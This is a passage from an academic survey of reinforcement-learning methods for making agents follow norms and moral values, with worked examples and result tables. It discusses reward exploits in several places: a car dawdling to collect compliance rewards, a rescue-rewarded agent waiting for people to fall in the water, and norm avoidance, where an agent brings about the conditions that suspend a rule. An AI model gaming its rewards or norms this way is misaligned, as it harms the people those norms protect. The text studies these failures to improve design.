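A series of constrained problems can, however, express an order of priority, and solving them is one way to compute the norms-first rule. The designer maximises V_N, then V_E with V_N held at its best value, then V_0 with both held. In the case of the stolen food crate, a designer who instead required V_N = 0 and V_E = 3 from the start would find that no policy meets both limits, a conflict that the published embedding does not flag.

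Limits can also require some praiseworthy conduct without requiring all of it. Suppose the designer of the 2021 civility game requires V_N = 0 and a V_E of at least 1.2, half the maximum. The agent can meet these limits by using the bin half the time and leaving the litter on the verge the other half, which gives it a V_0 of 1.43. No ethical weight reliably produces this result, because the agent never uses the bin below a weight of 0.7 and always uses it above 0.7, while at exactly 0.7 the two choices are equally good for it.

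### Penalties derived from a logic of norms

Whether the designer uses limits or penalties, somebody has to say which acts are violations. A traffic code shows how hard this can be. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but in some places they may turn right if it is safe. Before a machine can apply this rule, somebody has to specify that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission is an exception to the prohibition, and what counts as safe.

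Emery Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* hands this work to a theorem prover. The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which a rule can hold in general and still give way to an exception or a stronger rule. Some norms say what the agent must or may do, and others say what counts as what. At each step, a program called the normative supervisor does the following:

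1. It translates the facts of the current state into the logic and adds the norms.
2. It checks whether the prover can derive that the agent's chosen action is forbidden.
3. If so, the agent gets a fixed penalty. Otherwise it gets zero.

Neufeld calls an MDP with a task reward and this penalty a compliance MDP. An act that breaks three norms gets the same penalty as an act that breaks one, so the penalty is closer to a yes-or-no judgment than the Barcelona group's count of broken norms is.

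Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's penalty total, so the policies with the best total stay the same. This supports the defender's claim that the number only marks violations, although a designer who merges the two rewards still has to choose an ethical weight that suits the size of the penalty.

Permissions have an effect here, unlike in the 2022 formula for the normative reward, where the designer has to invent a new action name for every exception. Neufeld showed this with a Pac-Man game on a 5 × 3 grid. Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

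| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Task reward and penalties | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only, with forbidden moves blocked | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Both penalties and blocking | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

In the last two rows, the supervisor blocked forbidden moves during the test games. An agent trained without penalties then played badly because its plans relied on the blocked moves, whereas an agent trained with penalties had already learned to plan without those moves.

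Pac-Man trained with penalties alone still ate a ghost about once every seven games. Blocking reduced this to once in a thousand games, so nearly all of these violations were avoidable and the training hadn't found an ethical policy.

When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the agents trained with penalties went back to eating 0.851 ghosts per game, the same as the agent with no penalties. In a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, Pac-Man at first kept avoiding both despite the same permission. The permission was clear in the logic, but the learner couldn't detect when it applied, because its description of the maze recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colours. Once Neufeld added the colours, Pac-Man ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones.

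Neufeld also tried giving the norms strict priority in the larger maze. Pac-Man stayed where it started because any move carried some risk of eating a ghost. The delivery robot that never leaves its depot has the same problem.

### Duties that arise after a violation

The compliance MDP has trouble with duties that apply only when an earlier duty has not been met, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, suppose drivers must keep 10 metres from the cars in front of and behind them. If the car behind gets too close, the driver should slow down to leave more space in front.

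Neufeld illustrates the difficulty using three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. The agent ought to do *a*, and if it doesn't, it ought to do *b*. In the compliance MDP, *a* gets no penalty, but *b* and *c* both get the full penalty because neither is *a*. The agent therefore has no moral reason to prefer *b* to *c*, even though it was told to do *b* if it didn't do *a*.

The Barcelona group's formula can handle some duties that arise from breaking another duty, if the second duty comes at a later step. For example, if missing an appointment makes an apology obligatory, the agent loses points for missing the appointment and loses more for putting off the apology. But the designer has to build this sequence into the states and actions by hand.

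Restraining bolts, named after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*, offer a more systematic solution. In the original version, by De Giacomo and colleagues, the agent gets an extra reward whenever its behaviour satisfies a rule written in temporal logic. Each rule has its own reward, so the designer can assign one reward to a primary duty and another to the duty that applies when the agent violates the first.

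AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), by Neufeld and Agata Ciabattoni, explains why rewarding compliance goes wrong. One example is the rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the car earns the reward on every step without a pedestrian. It may therefore learn to dawdle to collect more rewards.

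For example, suppose a car loses 1 point on each of two steps and gains 20 on the third, when it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving totals 14.3, while waiting forever, at a loss of 1 point per step, totals −10. Now suppose there are no pedestrians and the car gains an extra 4 points for every step on which it satisfies the crossing rule. Driving then totals 25.1 and waiting forever totals 30, so the car never arrives.

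Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan showed that in some settings, every choice of rewards leads the agent either to dawdle or to ignore the norm. Their normative restraining bolts therefore punish violations instead of rewarding compliance. The car then earns nothing by waiting, so it drives. The Barcelona group's normative reward also gives an agent zero for obeying a norm.

The design follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as a rule whose violation necessarily triggers a sanction. This precedent doesn't fully answer Knoks and Slavkovik, because we usually think a sanction is deserved because the act was wrong, not that the sanction makes the act wrong. Anderson's analysis also requires only that a sanction follow, while a reward function must specify its size.

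Designers of normative restraining bolts had to find the size of each penalty by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changed. A newer version, ordered normative restraining bolts, calculates the sizes. The designer ranks the norms, and the algorithm treats each one as a separate objective. It finds penalties large enough that an optimal agent breaks the norms as little as possible, giving priority to higher-ranked norms. Designers can also switch individual norms on and off.

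In one test, an agent gathers resources on a grid. It must reach a market by a deadline and stay out of dangerous areas, with the deadline ranked higher. It can't leave its starting area without crossing a dangerous one, so it crosses once. Later it could collect more resources by crossing another dangerous area, but it takes the safe route. The agent still follows the weaker duty after a stronger one has overridden it, which is the behavior we want.

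### Agents that reason about their obligations

Penalties shape an agent during training, but the trained agent has no record of why it avoids an act. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that the only justification available for a decision is that it maximised the reward. Several researchers have therefore added explicit reasoning about obligations.

Lisa Dargasz, in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, follows the philosopher John Horty in giving the agent a set of default rules, each of which links a morally relevant fact to an obligation. For example, if someone is in the water, the agent ought to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, the agent ought not to push them off. When two obligations conflict, a ranking of the rules determines which takes precedence. The agent learns the rules and the ranking from a "moral judge", such as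 a group of people affected by the system, who corrects the agent when it makes a mistake.

Once the agent has identified its obligation, different components carry it out. A neural network trained on rescues takes over when someone needs rescuing. A shield blocks moves that would probably push someone off the bridge. Otherwise, another network delivers the package.

Dargasz compared this agent with one trained by the Barcelona group's method. She used the penalty for pushing as R_N and the reward for rescuing as R_E. The weight calculation gave 0.53 for the starting position alone but 3.56 for all positions, because an agent about to complete its delivery must still be willing to turn back. She trained with a weight of 3.45 and ran 1,000 test episodes for each agent.

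| Agent | Deliveries | People pushed | Rescues | Episodes with someone in the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-based | 1,000 | 44 | 631 | 631 |
| Merged reward | 1,000 | 0 | 874 | 874 |

Both agents carried out a rescue whenever one was needed. The reason-based agent made fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery before anybody fell in. It made 44 pushes because the judge had taught it that rescuing outranks not pushing, so it pushed people aside whenever the two rules conflicted. The other agent waited one step for the person on the bridge to move and still arrived in time. The rules conflicted in these cases because they were based only on where people were, not on how much time was left.

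The agent trained on the merged reward learned where a person would fall in, went there, and waited for the accident. A reward for rescuing people gives an agent no reason to prevent them from needing rescue. With penalties and rewards of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would lose only 0.1 ethical points by pushing someone in and pulling them out one step later.

A penalty for each step that someone spends in the water would remove this incentive, because preventing the fall would then be best. Dargasz's choice to express the duty as praise instead of a penalty therefore matters. Her comparison still tests whether the agent does its duty, because the strict definition of an ethical policy requires the agent to collect all the praise it can, which makes a duty expressed as praise as binding as one expressed as a penalty.

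Dargasz also tested her agent with random outcomes, always starting from a conflict between the two rules. With a 50% chance that a collision would push someone in and a 10% chance per step that the person in the water would drown, the agent rescued people in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone in 456. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it rescued people in only 413 episodes and pushed someone in 450. The agent ranked the two rules the same way in both tests. She argues that this is reasonable if the judge doesn't know the odds, but acknowledges that the result at 30% makes the ranking harder to accept. A method based on expected totals would at least respond to such a change.

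The shield caused the same trouble as blocking did in Pac-Man. One version had two bridges, and a person who never moved blocked one of them. An agent trained without the shield and then run with it for 1,000 episodes made no deliveries. It kept trying to enter the blocked bridge. When the agent trained with the shield on, it used the other bridge and made all 1,000 deliveries.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) applies a logic of obligation while the agent is computing its policy. A designer can require, for example, that the agent have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal without passing through a hazard. The algorithm starts with a policy that meets this requirement. It then goes through the states one at a time and switches to a better action if the policy would still meet the requirement.

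This kind of rule tolerates a stated amount of risk, so it could let the delivery robot leave its depot.

The algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no single permitted change can improve. If a better policy requires changes in two states, and either change alone breaks the rule, the algorithm never finds it. This happened in a grid with six states. Makarova and Abbas then let the algorithm try random permitted actions, and with the best setting it reached the true optimum in 42 of 100 runs. That is a low rate for a problem small enough to solve by checking every policy. They leave conflicts between norms for later work.

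Their logic also bears on the argument about degrees. It defines an agent's duty as whatever holds when the agent acts optimally according to some value, so it derives a yes-or-no obligation from a quantity that comes in degrees. Knoks and Slavkovik get from rewards to right actions in the same way. But Makarova and Abbas see this as circular. To give each course of events the right value, the designer must already know which ones meet the obligation, so the value seems unnecessary.

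They also point to proofs that some requirements about the order of events can't be turned into step-by-step rewards that guarantee compliance. They suspect this is also true for the kind of logic they use, but this is not known. If they're right, some duties can't be enforced by any step-by-step penalty, however large.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, by Benoît Alcaraz, describes a learning agent guided by advisers that represent stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. The system is called "Pinocchio", after the puppet who needs Jiminy Cricket to tell him right from wrong. Each adviser puts forward arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can suspend a norm, and another can reinstate it. For instance, a ban on speeding might lapse if a passenger is seriously ill and apply again if the road is icy. Because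 writing these arguments by hand would take too long, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

Alcaraz warns that exceptions can lead to what he calls norm avoidance, where an agent may learn to bring about the circumstances that make a norm lapse. For example, a taxi that is allowed to speed with an ill passenger could learn to look for ill passengers when it is running late. It would never break a norm, so its penalties would always be zero.

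The ethical MDP has the same weakness, since an agent can escape the duty to return a wallet by avoiding the wallet's owner. Neufeld raises a related worry about conflicts. In the compliance MDP, a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital rightly escapes the penalty, but so does an agent that caused the emergency. In all three cases, the test for violations works as the designer specified, and the mistake is in the conditions under which the norm applies.

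### Agents trained under ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how well learning agents follow norms that have a strict order of priority. It contains 98 environments based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. The agent has its own task, such as reaching a green square, and the benchmark scores its moral conduct separately.

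In one environment, the agent can do nothing, in which case five people die. It can flip a switch, which diverts the trolley and kills three. Or it can push a bystander onto the track, which kills one and saves the five. One norm prohibits personally harming someone by pushing them, and the other prohibits harm in general, measured by the number of deaths. With the benchmark's usual settings, the higher norm has a weight of 200 and the lower norm a weight of 1. The total is scaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives these scores:

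| Action | Not pushing ranked first | Minimising harm ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The weights preserve the ranking for any difference large enough to count, but they also leave the lower norm with little effect on the total. When not pushing is ranked first, an agent that lets two more people die than necessary scores only 0.002 less. Users of the benchmark should check the score for each norm as well as the total, because the separate scores are more informative, as V_N and V_E are more informative than their sum.

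Minimising harm is also an odd prohibition, because an agent can comply with it to varying degrees. By Knoks and Slavkovik's standards, it is an evaluative aim, even though it is labelled deontic.

Rosen and colleagues trained agents with standard safe reinforcement learning methods, which maximise a task reward while keeping a cost within a limit. They report that these methods have important limitations when norms conflict, and call for more principled approaches. The benchmark can give the agent a single cost per step that combines all the norms, so the agent has to infer how the norms rank from the size of one number. The learner in the ethical environment faces a similar problem, but with a weight calculated so that the ethical policy ranks highest.

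The ethical MDP is the only one of these approaches that gives praiseworthy acts their own reward. Most of the others let an agent do more than its duty if this suits its task, but they don't encourage it to do so.

| Approach | Conflicts between norms | Exceptions | Acts beyond duty | Evaluative component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical MDP | The designer leaves out norms that exclude each other | Need separate action names | Required whenever they add to the highest attainable praise | Yes, R_E |
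| Svegliato and colleagues | May leave no permitted policy, unless there is a tolerance | The designer writes them into the principle | Optional, but compulsory if the exemplars do them | No |
| Compliance MDP | A priority order decides, with no penalty for the norm that gives way | Permissions override prohibitions | Optional and unrewarded | No |
| Ordered restraining bolts | A ranking decides, and the agent breaks norms as little as possible | The designer can write them into the norms | Optional and unrewarded | No |
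| Reason-based architecture | A ranking learned from a moral judge decides | A stronger reason overrides a weaker one | Optional and unrewarded | No |
| Makarova and Abbas | Left for later work | The designer writes them into the formula | Optional and unrewarded | Only an implicit value behind the obligations |
| Pinocchio | Advisers weigh the stakeholders' arguments | Arguments suspend norms or bring them back | Optional and unrewarded | No |
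| MoralityGym | A strict ranking decides | The designer writes them into each norm | Not scored | No separate one, though some norms come in degrees |

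## What happens to the two rewards when several values must be ranked?

The ethical MDP's guarantee covers one moral value at a time. A street robot may have to be civil, safe and honest at once, and its designer must decide what it should do when these values conflict.

### From one value to a ranked list

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extended the embedding to several values. The designer starts with a value system, a set of moral values ranked in a total order. Each value gets its own reward, and the result is called a multi-valued MDP.

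The ranking of values orders policies lexicographically, so a lower-ranked value matters only when policies tie on every higher-ranked one. A policy is ethical if no other policy ranks above it in this order.

The 2023 paper illustrates this with four actions in a single state. The columns below run from the highest-ranked value to the lowest.

| Action | Top value | Second value | Third value | Plain sum |
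|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| a₂ | 8 | 1 | −2 | 7 |
| a₃ | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| a₄ | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Action a₃ is the ethical choice because it ties with a₂ on the top-ranked value and beats it on the second. The other actions rank, from best to worst, a₂, a₄ and a₁.

Every finite environment has a policy that comes first in this way, so the group no longer needs the existence condition. The group also proves that some set of positive weights always makes an ethical policy the best one for an ordinary learner. The proof starts with the two lowest values. By the same argument as for the ethical weight, a large enough weight on the higher value prevents any gain on the lower one from making up for a loss on the higher one. The designer then merges the two rewards into one and repeats the step with the next value up.

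The weights only have to put the right policy first. In the table, a₃ already has the highest plain sum. But if a₃ became unavailable, an agent following the plain sum would choose a₄, even though a₂ ranks higher. The designer therefore has to recalculate the weights when the environment changes.

### One reward for each value

The multi-valued MDP gives each value a single reward instead of separate normative and evaluative rewards. This reward is positive for praiseworthy acts, negative for blameworthy acts and zero for neutral ones. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reason that an act can't promote and demote the same value at once. A designer can still calculate a value's reward by adding R_N and R_E, but the definition of an ethical policy uses only the total.

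This change removes a safeguard. In the earlier example, an agent could steal a crate of food to give more away. If the ban on stealing and the praise for giving belong to the same value, the theft totals 2 and the honest gift totals 1. Neither policy was ethical under the 2021 and 2022 definitions, but the theft is ethical under the 2023 definition if that value ranks first.

The ranking can also put the ideals of one value ahead of the duties of another. Suppose kindness ranks above safety, and a robot can hold a door for someone only by backing into a pedestrian. Holding the door earns 0.1 for kindness, and hitting the pedestrian loses 10 for safety. The robot holds the door because kindness ranks higher, even though nobody was owed the favour and the pedestrian had a right not to be hit.

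A multi-valued MDP can penalise an agent for mild incivility, such as leaving garbage in people's way, without prohibiting it. The earlier evaluative reward ignored negative scores.

A designer can separate duty from praise by treating a value's normative and evaluative parts as two values. The definition allows this because it permits a value whose reward is never positive. For a single original value, ranking the normative part first gives the norms-first order. With several values, the designer can rank all the normative parts above all the evaluative parts, and the robot then leaves the door alone. Splitting the values nearly doubles the number of rewards, which makes the weights harder to compute.

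### The agent's own task as a moral value

The group also includes the agent's task in the ranking, treating it as the value of achievement. Achievement is one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, and he based it on competence and personal success. The individual reward R_0 becomes the reward for achievement, so one procedure can handle the task and the moral values together.

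Achievement cannot rank first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues base this rule on the principle that the end doesn't justify the means, and say that achievement should rank below higher ethical standards such as not doing harm. But their formal definition only requires some value to rank above achievement, so a designer could rank comfort first, achievement second and safety third. A car with that ranking would avoid bumps in the road but run over a pedestrian to save time.

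Treating the task as a moral value also changes which agents count as ethical. In the earlier papers, an agent that used the bin and then strolled around before going to work was ethical, though not ethical-optimal. Now an ethical policy must also do as well on achievement as the higher-ranked values allow, so the strolling agent is no longer ethical, solely because it is late.

### A car with three values

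The 2023 paper tests the method on a small grid with a car, two pedestrians and some bumpy areas. The car can move up, left or right, by up to two cells per step. The pedestrians' routes are partly random, and they sometimes stop for a step. The designer ranks safety first, comfort second and achievement third.

The car gains 14 points for arriving and loses 1 for every other step. It loses 10 safety points for running into a pedestrian and 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy area. Neither moral value has any positive reward, so the experiment has no counterpart to using the bin. A car that does nothing blameworthy gets zero for both moral values, the highest possible total.

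The algorithm has three steps:

1. It computes the policies that are best for at least one set of positive weights. There were 14 of these from the starting position.
2. It sorts them by the ranking and takes the first. This policy reaches the destination without hitting anyone or driving over a bump, and has an achievement total of 6.
3. It looks for weights that keep this policy ahead of the others, with the weight on achievement fixed at 1.

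The policy that maximizes only achievement scores 10 on it, with totals of −20 and −7.5 on the two moral values. The ethical policy scores 4 points lower on achievement. A Q-learning agent trained on the merged reward learned the ethical policy.

The algorithm returned weights of 0.75 and 0.55 for the two moral values, but any large enough weights would do equally well in this example. The third step is meant to keep the weights small, because the group assumes that ethical rewards are costly for the designer. It does this by minimising the ethical policy's merged score. Here both moral totals are zero, so that score is 6 whatever the moral weights are.

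In their 2026 article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues again use the example of a car with three values: safety, comfort and achievement. They report that the car's ethical behaviour depends on how these values are ordered. In the 2023 results, one policy is best on both safety and comfort from that starting position, so swapping those two values would change nothing. Moving achievement up to second place could change the car's behaviour, for example by letting it drive over a bump to arrive sooner.

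### The cost of adding values

To measure computing time, the group used WalkRoom, an artificial grid with one dimension for each value. Moving along a dimension brings a penalty for the corresponding value, so the agent should reach a goal with as little movement as possible along the highest-ranked dimensions. The researchers tried two to nine values and two to nine cells per dimension, with ten runs of each combination. These are the 2023 averages for seven cells per dimension:

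| Values | States | Time for the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Half of the 64 combinations took at most 10 seconds, but 13 took more than 10 hours. The paper attributes the growth to the size of the grid and the number of values, but in WalkRoom each added value also multiplies the number of states. Going from four values to seven made the calculation take about 3,000 times as long, while the number of states grew 343-fold, so the time per state rose about ninefold. A designer who splits three moral values into duty and praise would also go from four rewards to seven, but the number of states would stay the same, so the calculation time should grow much less than it does in the table.

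The first step takes nearly all the time. With seven values, sorting the policies and finding the weights took about a hundredth of a second. A designer who changes the ranking can reuse the first step's result, because that step doesn't depend on the ranking.

A designer can avoid the weights by using an agent that learns directly from ranked rewards. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give a family of algorithms for such agents and prove that the algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies. But these algorithms require a special learner, whereas the Barcelona group wants an environment in which an ordinary learner learns to behave ethically.

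### Does one ranking fit every situation?

Knoks and Slavkovik find that the multi-valued model fits their analysis much better than the other two approaches they examine, by Abel and colleagues and by Noothigattu and colleagues, partly because several rewards can represent several kinds of moral reason. The first of their two objections to the model is that the relative importance of the values never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to have dinner with a friend, but keeping a promise to drive the friend to hospital may matter more than staying to play with the child.

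A fixed ranking gets one of these cases wrong because, like the norms-first rule, it doesn't account for how much is at stake. If promises rank first, the child drowns. If welfare ranks first, the friend waits for the ambulance, at least if the friend's need counts only as a promise.

The 2023 paper partly anticipates this objection, noting that bioethicists treat autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice as equally important at first sight but often prioritise some over others depending on the application. A hospital and a bank can therefore use different rankings, and switching between them takes little computation. Choosing a ranking for each application doesn't help with the promise, because the same agent may face both situations on the same day.

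The designer could also write the context into the rewards, for instance by giving no reward for keeping a promise while someone is drowning. That works for the emergencies the designer thinks of. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) proposes a broader version for cars, with value hierarchies from stakeholders and context-dependent rules for handing over control. In its example, a dog runs onto the road, and the car must injure it, hit a barrier or swerve into oncoming traffic, where another autonomous car might make space.

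A weighted sum is less rigid than a ranking, even if the weights never change. With a weight of 2 on promises and 1 on welfare, a drowning that counts for 100 welfare points outweighs a dinner that counts for 1, and a lift to hospital that counts for 50 outweighs a game that counts for 1. But somebody has to justify those numbers, and a ranking doesn't need them.

### Is achievement a moral value?

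Knoks and Slavkovik's second objection is that achievement belongs to self-interest rather than morality. If achievement always ranked last, the agent would choose the most rational of the moral policies, which they find natural. But they say that if achievement may rank higher, the designer sometimes trains the agent to behave immorally.

I think what happens to the two rewards depends on what ranks below achievement. Suppose the designer ranks norms first, achievement second and praise third. The agent follows the norms, does its job, and chooses the most praiseworthy of the equally effective ways to do it. It may leave litter on the verge when it is in a hurry, but that isn't immoral if using the bin isn't a duty.

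The objection is much stronger against the model as published, where each value has a single reward. If civility ranks below achievement, the agent may skip the bin to save time, but it may also throw the garbage at somebody, because the designer can't make the ideal optional without also making the duty optional. Relabelling achievement as a non-moral objective wouldn't solve this, since the ranking and the resulting behaviour would stay the same.

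### Letting people choose between policies

*Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025), a paper from the same institute, does not use a fixed ranking. Its method computes the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one value without losing on another. The people responsible then choose from this set.

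The example is a firefighter in a burning building with four occupants. One value is professionalism, which includes following safety rules, and the other is proximity, which emphasises the needs of the community. A cautious protocol that assesses the situation, puts out the fire and then evacuates everyone scores 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity. The algorithm found 50 Pareto-optimal protocols. The one with the highest proximity score starts evacuating people at once and scores 0.48 for professionalism and 0.74 for proximity.

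This paper reintroduces norms in a different form, as a protocol that gives each action in each state a number between 0 and 1. An action with 0 is forbidden, one with 1 is obligatory, and one with a number in between is permitted and recommended to that degree. But the procedure in the example recovers only one action for each state, so that action is obligatory and all others are forbidden. A firefighter who follows such a protocol cannot go beyond duty, because the protocol makes the chosen conduct a duty.

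### Learning values from what people do

All these methods need someone to write the rewards. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn them in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that all members of a society agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them, so the learning has two stages.

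In the first stage, experts compare pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and indicate how much better one serves a given value. If the two trajectories have totals A and B for that value, the comparison has the score

y = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

A score of 0.5 means the two options are equally good, and a score near 1 means the first is much better. A neural network learns a reward for the value, fitted to reproduce these scores. In the second stage, inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights on the values that best explain how a particular person behaves.

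The result is a weighted sum instead of a ranking. In one example, a driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway, whereas with a ranking that put efficiency first, the driver would take the city route.

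Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents. In a firefighter scenario with 1,200 states, it recovered the agents' weights to within about 0.002. On a map based on Shanghai's roads, it reproduced the agents' routes but not always their weights. For an agent with weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also use less fuel, so the agent's routes looked partly like those of someone who cared about sustainability. If a faster but dirtier road opened, the learned weights could predict the wrong route.

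These tests were also easier than learning from people. The researchers generated the comparisons from known rewards, with 10,000 pairs for the firefighters and 7,000 for the roads. In the second stage, they used the simulated agents' exact policies instead of a sample of their behaviour.

The method has one reward per value, so it doesn't separate duty from praise. It doesn't represent norms explicitly, but a norm can affect the model through its consequences, for example if violating it may lead to a state in which the agent is caught and punished. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the approach to whole societies, also uses one reward per value.

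More data of the same kind wouldn't recover the distinction. Comparisons show which of two courses of action is better, but not whether the worse one is permissible. Without further assumptions, they also determine the totals only up to a constant. Totals of 0, −1 and −3 produce the same comparisons as totals of 5, 4 and 2, so the learner can't tell which total means that the agent has done nothing wrong. Demonstrations have a similar limit, because someone who takes litter to the bin every day because they think they must behaves just like someone who does it out of generosity. To learn the person's motive, a researcher would have to ask them, or ask other people whether they would blame someone who left the litter behind.
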